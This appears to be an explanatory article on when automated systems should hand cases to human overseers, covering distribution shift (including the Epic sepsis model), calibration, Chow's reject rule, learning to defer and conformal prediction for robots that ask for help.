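# Human oversight of AI decisions, and why automated systems hand unfamiliar cases to people

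## What a handoff is, and why unfamiliar cases cause one

A handoff is the transfer of a case, or of control, from an automated system to a person. Systems that do routine work alone usually depend on handoffs. A car that steers itself along a motorway signals the driver to take the wheel when it reaches roadworks where the lane markings are gone. A bank's telephone bot answers questions about balances, but transfers a caller to a member of staff when she explains that her father has died and she wants to close his account. Hospital software that checks head scans for bleeding clears most of them and passes one with a middling score to a radiologist.

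In each case, software handles most of the volume and a person handles the rest, but what the person receives differs a lot. The driver gets a moving car and very little time. The bank worker gets a grieving customer who has already explained herself to a machine. The radiologist gets a picture and a number, and can usually spend a few minutes on them.

### Three ways to share the work

Designers divide the work between software and people in one of three ways, or in some mixture of them:

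- The system advises and a person decides. The scan software marks a suspicious region and gives a probability, and a radiologist writes every diagnosis.
- The system decides and refers some cases. The bank's bot settles most calls itself and transfers a few.
- The system acts while a person watches. The car drives, and the driver is supposed to keep an eye on the road.

Each arrangement can go wrong in a different way. When the system only advises, the person has the case from the start, so strictly speaking there is no handoff, and the danger is that she relies on bad advice. When the system refers cases to staff, they never see the ones it should have referred but didn't. A person who watches the system can in principle see everything, but she has to notice trouble in time and then act on a case she hasn't been working on.

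This way of sorting systems comes from research on automation in cockpits and control rooms. An early scale by Sheridan and Verplank ranked systems on a ten-step line, from a person doing everything to a machine acting alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and let the designer set a level of automation for each. The split matters because two systems can be about equally automated overall and leave people with quite different jobs. A scan reader automates the analysis and leaves the choice to the doctor, while a self-steering car automates all four stages and leaves the driver to watch. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also warned that automation changes what people do and does not simply reduce their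 work.

The basic weakness of having someone watch a machine is that the better the machine usually works, the less practice the watcher gets. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an early experiment in which thirty people ran a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. While the automation worked, people gained most from having the machine carry out the actions. When it failed, the people who had relied on it to do this recovered worse. Thirty people in a simulator is thin evidence on its own.

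*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight, the wider term, as "deliberate human activity" meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task. On this account, one or more people must monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the job, train people for it and give it a place in the organisation; a colleague happening to spot an error doesn't count. Oversight succeeds if harms become rarer and less severe.

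Gaube and colleagues name three aims for oversight, each more demanding than the one before:

- Handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence.
- Error detection: a person spots inadequate behaviour and decides whether to override it.
- Synergy: a person corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, up to the point where the pair outperforms both the person and the machine working separately.

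Handover is the handoff seen from the person's side. It is the easiest of the three because something, usually an alarm or a referral, prompts the person to act. Error detection has no such prompt, so a radiologist who answers every request for a second look still has to catch the scan that the software misread with high confidence. Synergy also requires the person to leave good outputs alone, since overriding them does damage too.

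All three aims assume that a person can see the problem and do something about it. Gaube and colleagues list the practical conditions for this. The relevant signs must reach the overseer, who must notice them among everything else on the screen and interpret them correctly. She then needs the authority and skill to act, and an effective action must still be available. Gaube and colleagues warn that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it gives someone the responsibility without these means.

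### Two reasons for keeping a person

People defend human oversight on two easily confused grounds. The first is competence, since the system may be unable to handle the case. The second is answerability, since a person ought to answer for the decision however capable the system is. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) draws roughly this distinction. Its practical reasons are that people can take over when systems malfunction and can check for inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. Its ethical reasons are accountability and the preservation of human judgment in decisions that affect people's lives. The paper also lists the law as a reason, and the European Union's AI Act does require natural persons to oversee high-risk systems, but the Act is better seen as a rule that rests on both grounds than as a separate one.

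The difference becomes clear when the system improves. Suppose a bank's lending software came to predict defaults better than any loan officer. The competence reason for keeping the officer would mostly disappear, but an applicant refused a mortgage might still want a person who can explain the refusal, reconsider it, and be held to account if it was unjust. A driverless taxi that has stopped in front of a flooded street, by contrast, needs help because it cannot judge the depth of the water. If next year's model can, few people would insist on consulting a human.

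The two reasons also call for handing off different cases. If the worry is competence, the system should pass on the cases it is likely to get wrong, and the number of handoffs should fall over time. If the worry is answerability, it should pass on cases with serious consequences, including easy ones.

A human overseer can be present and serve neither purpose. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which four groups of three experts oversaw an AI system that had graded student tests. The experts had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. The organisers told them that university regulations required a human overseer, which concerns answerability, and asked them to look for errors, which takes competence. Participants often tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were about interface design and did not measure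 how many errors people caught. Still, a person can hardly judge an answer in 15 seconds, and it is hard to see what being answerable for the grade would then mean. Faas and colleagues adopt an earlier test by Sterz and colleagues, under which an overseer is effective only if she has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see that it needs changing, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted, for example) and the intention to do the job properly.

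### How a trained model fails on unfamiliar cases

The competence reason would matter less if systems failed in obvious ways. Trained models often don't, and the cause lies in how they work.

A trained model is a formula with adjustable numbers. During training, a program adjusts those numbers until the formula's outputs match the known answers for past cases. The formula then gives outputs for new cases, and these are good to the extent that the new cases resemble the old ones. An unfamiliar situation is one unlike those the developers built the system for, or trained or tested it on. The formula still gives an output in that situation, but without the resemblance that makes its outputs good.

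The output can even grow more certain as a case moves further from the training data, as an invented example shows. A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results into a total $z$, and converts the total to a probability with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Say there is one blood measurement $x$, and training has produced $z = 0.5x - 5$. A patient with $x = 10$ gets a 50% risk, and one with $x = 14$ gets 88%. Now suppose that no patient in the training records had a value above 14, and someone arrives with $x = 20$. The formula returns 99%, with no sign that the value is outside the range of the training records. Large neural networks are far more complicated, but a network that sorts images typically ends in a similar step, which turns raw scores for the possible labels into shares that add up to 100%. If the only labels are "bleeding"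 and "no bleeding", the network will divide the 100% between them even when the scan shows a knee.

A distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes this problem in medicine, where the patients whose data trained a model may not match the patients it is meant to help.

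A system's inputs can change. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, recorded an example as COVID-19 arrived. The hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so it is unclear whether the model had become less accurate. Some of the extra alerts may well have been right, because the patients who remained after hospitals cancelled elective surgery were sicker on average. But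 staff had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could lead them to respond wrongly.

The relationship between the inputs and the right answer can also change while the inputs look the same as before. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of recommendations on documenting medical data, mentions the rapid fall in deaths from an infectious disease once an effective vaccine arrives. A model trained on records from before the vaccine, with no field for vaccination, would give a vaccinated 70-year-old the old risk of death, which is now far too high. A detector of unusual inputs would not flag the case, because thousands of earlier patients had the same test results. A doctor who judges cases one at a time may miss the change as well. Gaube and colleagues assign this kind of problem to a separate layer of oversight,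 in which developers or safety officers monitor results in bulk over days or weeks.

*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different types of shift occur together more often than not. For example, a hospital with different admission rules may get different patients and also a different link between symptoms and disease. Two datasets can also have similar inputs and similar outcomes but differ in how the two are related, so checking inputs and outcomes separately is not enough to rule out shift.

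### A measured failure, and how typical it is

The Epic Sepsis Model is also the best-known case of a deployed model that did worse than its developer had reported. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores against 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's medical centre in 2018 and 2019. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5, a perfect model would get 1, and the Epic model got 0.63. It set off alerts in 18% of the hospitalisations (6,971) but missed 67% of the cases of sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). The 843 cases it caught made up about 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert.

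Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Part of the gap exists because the two analyses measured different things, so distribution shift does not explain all of it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. His team used a definition closer to the official one and dropped scores that came after a clinician had already acted. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms.

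A pattern can be real in a model's training data but not help when the model is used. For example, the first version of the sepsis model included antibiotic orders among its predictors. In past records, these orders are an excellent sign of sepsis because doctors place them when they suspect it. But they are nearly useless for warning doctors, because the warning has to come before the order.

The spread of results across hospitals is better evidence of shift than the Michigan gap. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version's AUC in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Some of that range comes from differences in how researchers tested the model.

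Epic released a better second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Each site had first tuned the model on its own past patients. That probably helped, but nobody ran the untuned model alongside, so how much is unknown. The sites still differed. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to send an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare at 37, so a nurse moving between them would have to relearn what a score means. Depending on the site, 13% to 26% of the encounters above its 60% threshold involved sepsis.

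Epic advises against relying on the new version's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count has come back. At Michigan, this limitation affected 30% of the encounters with sepsis, because the patient met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. Clinicians have to judge these cases without a reliable score, so Epic's instructions amount to a handoff.

Drops on outside data, like the one at Michigan, vary widely across medicine but are modest on average. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a 2022 review, could compare results on inside and outside data for 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, but individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, published in April 2026, cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. It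 attributes the losses partly to shortcut learning, where a model relies on traces of a particular scanner rather than on the disease.

Newer reviews show much the same pattern. For models that diagnose lupus, an autoimmune disease, *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports that average sensitivity (the share of true cases found) was 0.92 in studies with internal tests only and 0.90 in studies with independent ones. The averages are close, but the prediction interval, the range in which a further study's result would plausibly fall, runs from 0.32 to 0.99. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose slightly at a new hospital, from 96.4% to 98.2%, and a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A hospital can't tell from a published average whether the model it buys will perform as well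 on its own patients.

### Confidence and calibration

A wrong answer does less harm if the system reports low confidence in it, because low confidence can trigger a handoff. These reports are useful when the system is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated system gives answers at 90% confidence, 90% of them are right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

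ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 leading language models on 200 private multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. An answer given at 90% costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident errors are expensive. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly states 25% each time averages 0.1875.

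Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, at 0.103, about the same as the single human tester, who scored 0.105 with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. That count is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. However, 0.25 is the worst average a perfectly calibrated model can get, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. It stated a confidence of either about 25% or 80% to 100% for nearly all its answers, and it was badly overconfident on questions about spatial reasoning and about exact words in well-known books.

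Some of the questions could only be answered by guessing, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. These questions were the main source of miscalibration, because the models were underconfident on them. They gave their guesses 25% confidence but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most uses. In a system that refers doubtful cases to people, underconfidence leads to some unnecessary referrals, while overconfidence means that people miss cases they should have seen.

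A system that is well calibrated in one setting may also be poorly calibrated in another. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines a technique that replaces a single answer with a set of candidates, sized so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate. The researchers sized the sets using eight language models under various settings for numerical precision and output randomness, then ran the models under one fixed setting. Only the settings changed, not the nature of the questions. On one dataset, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time on average when the settings matched. When they didn't, the average fell to 63.9%, and to 50.8% for the least favourable choice of setting. On a set of commonsense questions, it fell from 91.2% to 82.7% and 78.9% respectively, and on another dataset it barely changed.

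Training can improve calibration on unfamiliar cases. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method that uses mathematics problems to train models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The gains in calibration carried over to science and trivia questions, though gaps between stated confidence and accuracy remained. Calibration on unfamiliar cases is therefore a matter of degree, and a designer who wants to use confidence to choose which cases go to a person has to measure calibration on the kind of cases the system will meet.

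### The arithmetic of rare events

Developers can collect unfamiliar cases and retrain the system on them, but it takes a long time for this to stop the handoffs. The example below shows why, using invented frequencies to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event on the road, such as a mattress lying in the lane, a horse trotting towards the traffic, or a police officer waving cars through a red light. If each kind occurs only once per 100 million miles, one or another of them still occurs every 10,000 miles on average. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would therefore meet about one a year.

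A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week encounters about 400 of these events every week, but any particular kind only about once in 25 weeks. If the events fall at random, the chance that a given kind has still not appeared after 25 weeks is $e^{-1}$, about 37%. After half a year, some 3,700 of the 10,000 kinds would remain unseen, and roughly 150 of each week's 400 events would be of a kind new to the fleet. After a year, about 50 a week would still be new. This assumes that the developer needs only one example of each kind to fix it, which is optimistic.

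The least realistic assumption in this calculation is that all kinds of odd events are equally frequent. Some are much more common than others, so the fleet would meet those early and the number of surprises would fall faster at first. The rarest kinds would keep appearing for years. New kinds would also emerge, as happened with the COVID-19 patients in the sepsis wards. Most of these events would be harmless, and a good system would drive past many of them correctly without having seen anything similar. The share that needs a person can't be calculated this way and has to be measured.

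The same calculation applies to the people who receive the handoffs. If all of the fleet's 400 events a week went to people, and ten people shared them, each would handle 40 odd cases a week. But each would see any particular kind only once in 250 weeks, or about once in five years, so the person who takes over is usually new to the situation too. Whether people cope better than the system with a case new to both is an empirical question that this calculation can't answer.

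## How a system decides to pass a case to a person

A system has to decide without human help when to hand off a case, so its designers must choose the triggers in advance. The simplest triggers are short rules. Others depend on the model's estimate of its own chance of error, on a comparison between the model and the person who would take over, or on a separate program that looks for unusual inputs.

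### Fixed rules

Under a fixed rule, the system passes every case that meets a stated condition to a person. A bank may send any transfer above £10,000 to a member of staff, and a call-centre bot may transfer anyone who mentions a death. A carmaker may limit its self-driving software to motorways in dry weather. These limits define the software's operating domain, and the car has to hand control back to the driver when it is about to leave that domain.

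A fixed rule that sends transfers above a certain size to a person works however bad the model is. Fraud software may badly misjudge a payment of £12,000, but a person will still review it if it is above the limit. Fixed rules also suit cases where a person is kept involved so that someone is answerable for the decision. For example, a lender can promise that an officer will read every application it is about to refuse.

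Rules are crude, though. Most large transfers are harmless, and a fraudster who learns the limit will send £9,900. A rule also covers only what somebody foresaw, so it is little help with a mattress in the lane or a horse trotting towards traffic. A rule about the weather, unlike one about a sum of money, depends on the system's perception, because a car that should stop driving itself in fog has to detect the fog first.

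### Confidence thresholds

A confidence threshold is more selective, because it refers only the cases where the model's best answer has a low probability. Chow derived the best threshold in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a referral carries a penalty of $c$ and a right answer carries none. If the model gives its best answer a probability of $p$, the average penalty for answering is $1-p$. The system should therefore answer when $p$ is above $1-c$ and refer the case otherwise.

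*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates Chow's rule with a yes-or-no question and a referral cost of 0.2. The system answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and refers everything in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same answer, so a model can be badly calibrated at most levels of confidence and still refer the right cases, as long as it puts each case on the correct side of both thresholds.

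When the reviewer also makes mistakes, the rule has to count their cost. Suppose an error costs 100, a review costs 5 and the reviewer errs in 2% of cases. A referral then costs 5 for the review plus $0.02 \times 100 = 2$ for the reviewer's mistakes, or 7 on average. If the system has a probability $p$ of being wrong, keeping the case costs $100p$ on average. The system should therefore refer the case when $100p > 7$, or when $p$ is above 7%.

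To see what the threshold does, suppose a well-calibrated model receives 1,000 cases. It has a 1% chance of error on 800 of them, a 10% chance on 150, and a 40% chance on the other 50.

| Cases referred | Errors by the system | Error rate on the cases it keeps | Errors by the reviewer | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 4.3% | 0 | 4,300 |
| The 50 riskiest | 23 | 2.4% | 1 | 2,650 |
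| The 200 riskiest | 8 | 1.0% | 4 | 2,200 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | – | 20 | 7,000 |

The 7% threshold refers 200 cases and has the lowest total cost in the table. The first 50 referrals remove 20 of the system's errors, the next 150 remove 15, and the last 800 would remove only 8. Chow proved that this pattern is general. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve relating errors to referrals equals the threshold, so early referrals remove the most errors per case, and later ones remove fewer as the target error rate falls. With these costs, referring every case is worse than referring none, though other costs would give a different answer.

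Designers often can't quantify the harm an error would cause. They can instead use selective prediction, in which they limit the share of cases that the system may refer and derive the threshold from that limit. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) contrasts this method with Chow's approach. Selective prediction suits an organisation with a fixed number of reviewers, but a case with the same risk may get a review in a quiet week and not in a busy one.

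### The cases that a threshold misses

Suppose the model estimates a 1% chance of error on an unfamiliar case, but the true chance is 40%. Based on the estimate, keeping the case costs an average of 1 and referring it costs 7, so the system keeps it. The true average cost of keeping it is 40. No reviewer sees the case, and the same thing happens each time a similar one arrives.

The blood-test formula described earlier does this. It gave the patient at 20 a 99% risk, which implies a 1% chance of error.

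The central weakness of confidence thresholds is that the signal for a handoff comes from the same model whose answer is in doubt, so whatever makes the answer wrong can also make the confidence misleading. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for referring a case, which help to explain when thresholds work. The first is ambiguity. If half the past patients with a certain set of results had the disease and half did not, a reasonable model will have learned a probability near 50%, and a threshold will catch the next such patient. Collecting more records of the same kind won't settle these cases, because the measurements don't distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't. The second reason is novelty, where the model had no similar cases to learn from and its confidence may be almost arbitrary.

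Tightening the threshold is an expensive way to catch unfamiliar cases. Suppose that 20 of the 800 apparently safe cases in the table are unfamiliar and each have a 40% chance of error. The system would then make about 16 errors on the 800 instead of 8, at a cost of 1,580. To catch the 20 by confidence alone, it would have to refer all 800, at a cost of 5,600, because it estimates the same 1% chance of error for each. A manager who knew that 20 of the cases were unfamiliar, but not which ones, would do better to let the system decide all 800.

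Chow's optimum assumes exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. A partial remedy is to set a separate threshold for each possible answer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that this gives a better trade-off than Chow's single threshold when the probabilities contain errors. For example, if a scan reader is usually overconfident when it answers "no bleeding", the hospital can require more confidence for that answer than for "bleeding". But the hospital can only learn about this overconfidence from cases it has already seen.

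An automated system that misclassifies a situation can fail to pass it to a person, as a crash in San Francisco shows. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate and published its review in January 2024. The review found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. One of the car's cameras had her legs in view, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

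The software misclassified the crash as a minor side impact and then pulled over, which is a sensible response to one. A fixed rule such as "after hitting a person, stay still and call for help" would have depended on the same classification. A single crash can't show how often such errors happen, but it shows that a well-designed trigger for a handoff can still fail when the information it relies on is wrong.

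### Comparing the system with the person

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every referral, but people are much better at some cases than at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed a method called learning to defer. The system's choice to defer a case, or leave it to a person, depends on how well that person is likely to do on it.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and does badly on melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's doubtful answer. In terms of the earlier costs, suppose the doctor errs in 30% of these cases rather than 2%. A referral then costs $5 + 30 = 35$, so the system should keep the case unless its own chance of error is above 35%. In general, it should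 defer case $x$ when

$$p_{\text{system}}(x) > p_{\text{person}}(x) + 0.05,$$

where each $p$ is a chance of error and 0.05 is the price of a review divided by the price of an error. If the person is equally good at everything, this is Chow's rule again.

By the same reasoning, if a judge is biased against a group of defendants, a less biased model should keep more of that group's cases. Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent, and found that the system as a whole became more accurate or fairer. They did not test it with real judges or doctors, because data on real decisions was hard to get.

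Mozannar and Sontag worked out how to train such a system when there are more than two possible answers. Their method adds "defer" to the list of answers the model can give. During training, "defer" counts as a correct answer on every example the expert got right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training produces the best possible policy.

Training the model and the deferral rule together can matter a lot when the model is simple. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of cases and an expert who is always right on the larger one. A simple model trained on all the cases may fit neither group. It would do better to concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert, but it can't learn to do this if its training doesn't account for the expert.

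Learning to defer needs records of what the expert decided in past cases, along with the correct answers. For unfamiliar cases, these records are as scarce as the model's own training data, so the system has to compare its own chance of error with the expert's, with little evidence about either.

### Several experts, and experts who get advice

Researchers have recently extended the method to teams of experts. Ideally, the system answers if it is at least as likely to be right as the best available expert, and otherwise sends the case to that expert. The rule is simple, but training a system to follow it is harder, as Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. A standard training method gives credit for the right answer and again for every expert who got it right, so an example that six of eight experts get right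 has seven times its usual influence on training. Such examples tend to be easy, so they draw the training away from borderline cases, where the choice of who answers matters most.

One attempted fix gives credit to only one correct expert per example. But it also lowers the scores of the other experts who were right, so a specialist in rare cases can stop being selected at all. This is a serious problem for handoffs, because rare cases are when the specialist is needed. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues instead score each expert independently. In their comparison on image datasets and a forest cover dataset, this was the only method that remained stable as the number of experts grew.

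Experts also differ in cost. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove guarantees for training methods that weigh each expert's accuracy against her cost. The guarantees apply whether the model is trained together with the deferral rule or the rule is added to a finished model. Adding the rule afterwards is likely to be more practical for a hospital or bank that buys its software.

A system can also choose what information to send with a case. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, let it pick both an expert and a source of advice, each with a fee. Suppose referring a case to a fraud officer costs 5, and each percentage point of error risk adds 1. She errs in 10% of a certain kind of case, but in only 4% if she has the customer's full payment history, which costs 3 to retrieve. The total is $5 + 10 = 15$ without the history and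 $5 + 3 + 4 = 12$ with it, so the system should retrieve the history and refer the case if its own chance of error is above 12%. Another officer might gain nothing from the same history. The system has to choose before it sees what the history contains.

All these methods leave the decision to either the system or a person alone, so information that only the other has can go unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible answers, each corresponding to one combination of two yes-or-no facts. The system has only the first fact and the person only the second, so each can narrow the answer down to two and is right half the time. No rule for choosing between them in advance can beat 50%. If the person gives the system the second fact, the system is right every time.

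Pugnana and colleagues therefore train a second version of the model that accepts a person's input, and ask for that input where it should improve the answer most, within a budget. They mention that doctors judging a patient with gut bleeding may consider whether he takes blood thinners, which a standard risk score leaves out. A handoff can ask for just that fact instead of a verdict. In their experiments, this approach beat learning to defer when people could supply richer information than a prediction alone.

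People's extra knowledge also makes it harder to decide when to call them. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the part of the system that assigns cases must be able to identify the cases where the person does better than the model. This is in general impossible if the person relies on information the system has no access to.

For instance, suppose many patients have identical charts, and a model is correct for 85% of them. Half of them have a grey complexion that isn't on the chart. The doctor is correct for 99% of the grey patients and 65% of the others, which averages 82%. Since the system can't distinguish the two groups, it compares 82% with 85% and keeps every case. Sending the doctor only the grey patients and leaving the rest to the model would raise accuracy to 92%. Better training can't close this gap, because the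 charts don't record complexion. Letting the doctor choose cases herself could close it, but then she would have to look at patients the system hadn't referred to her.

### Prediction sets and robots that ask

Another trigger counts how many answers remain plausible. It relies on conformal prediction, the technique mentioned earlier for building sets of candidate answers. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, set out the standard recipe. A designer takes some past cases that the model did not train on, say 99 of them, and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. For a 90% hit rate, she sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.85, then from now on the set for each new case contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. The right answer will be in the set at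 least 90% of the time:

$$P(\text{right answer in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha, \quad \text{with } \alpha = 0.1.$$

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) uses these sets to decide when a robot should act. A language model proposes next actions and gives each a probability. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the cup in the sink, and there are two cups on the table. If the model gives them 55% and 38%, both exceed 15%, so both stay in the set and the robot asks which one to take. If there is only one cup, at 96%, the robot goes ahead. The method is also designed to keep the sets small, because a robot could reach any hit rate by asking about everything.

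The guarantee is attractive because it holds even if the model's probabilities are poor. A bad model produces larger sets and more questions, but the sets still contain the right action equally often. However, the guarantee only covers the average over all cases. If 98% of a robot's tasks are ordinary and 2% are unfamiliar, the sets could contain the right action for 91% of the ordinary tasks and only 41% of the unfamiliar ones, and the overall rate would still be 90%.

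The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the cases used to set the cutoff. *INSIGHT* (2025), which tests ways of predicting when a robot needs help, states this condition and runs a separate test with unfamiliar objects and changed positions, where the guarantee no longer formally applies. The lower hit rates in the earlier audit of language models show that the condition matters in practice. So prediction sets correct for a model's general overconfidence, but they don't solve the problem of unfamiliar cases.

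A system can also give its set of possible answers to the person who takes over a case. Paat and Shen use these sets to choose which of several experts to consult, and each expert consulted then has to pick an answer from the set. In simulations based on real people's labels for images, this did better than consulting a random group. The risk with unfamiliar cases is that the set may not contain the right answer, and then an expert has to give a wrong one even if she recognises the image.

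A robot's task usually takes many steps, which makes the threshold harder to choose. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of going right and no mistake can be undone, the whole task succeeds only about 82% of the time. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore sets the threshold for asking an expert by running complete tasks and counting failures. This reflects what an owner cares about better than judging each step separately, since a slightly awkward grip may not matter by itself but can cause the robot to drop a cup later.

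### How well language models know when to ask

Language models now supply the probabilities in many of these systems, but their confidence is often a weak guide to when they need help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) examines robots that use a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, to choose among possible actions. When the researchers simply asked the model for the probability of each option, its estimates were significantly overconfident. The overconfidence was worst when the instruction was ambiguous or the robot could not do the task.

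When an instruction is ambiguous, the robot needs a short answer from the person who gave it. An answer won't help if the robot can't do the task, so somebody has to take over or teach it. A confidence score alone doesn't distinguish between these two situations.

Prediction sets can compensate for the overconfidence, but *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* found that they then become so large that the robot asks too often. People who get a stream of needless questions may stop reading them carefully. The researchers therefore adjusted the model's probabilities before building the sets, using a method inspired by models of how people form intentions. The robot then asked for help less often, and the sets still contained the right option at a high rate.

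Changing the model itself can also reduce unnecessary requests for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes a way to fine-tune language models, or train them further, so that their prediction sets are small. In its experiments on robot planning, the fine-tuned models produced smaller sets and fewer requests for help than the methods they were compared with. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* summarises another approach, which improves the language model's reasoning about a task before the sets are built and also reduces unnecessary questions.

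Asking fewer questions is an improvement only if the robot still asks the necessary ones. The guarantee covers this for tasks like those in the calibration data. For unfamiliar tasks, we can't tell from a lower rate of requests alone whether the model has become more competent or more confident; it could be either.

The way a model reports its confidence also limits what a threshold can do. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidence was nearly always either about 25% or at least 80%, so moving the threshold from 40% to 70% would barely change which cases go to a person. If a third of the answers were all at 25%, a designer could not use stated confidence to pick out the riskiest tenth of cases for referral.

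### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The remaining option is to check the input directly instead of relying on the model's confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a filter that sits in front of the model and compares each new case with the training data. If the case is too different, it goes to a person and the model never processes it. For the blood-test formula, the filter could simply refer any patient with a value above 14, the highest in the training records, which would have included the patient at 20.

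When a case has many measurements, checking each one separately isn't enough. An age of 25 and a hormone level typical of an 80-year-old may each be within the range of past records, even though no past patient had both. A detector therefore needs to measure the distance between whole cases, and somebody has to decide which differences matter. A scan from a new machine may register as very different and still be easy to read, while a small dark patch in an otherwise ordinary scan may be a disease that was absent from the model's training data.

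Hendrickx and colleagues list several advantages of a separate filter. It works with any model, a buyer can add it to software already in use, and it is clear why a case was referred. It can respond to rare events, broken sensors, and inputs doctored to fool the model. Its main drawback is that it doesn't take into account the model's record of mistakes, so it will refer unusual cases that the model handles well and leave the model to decide ordinary-looking ones that it regularly gets wrong. A system that needs to catch both ambiguous and novel cases will usually need a confidence threshold as well.

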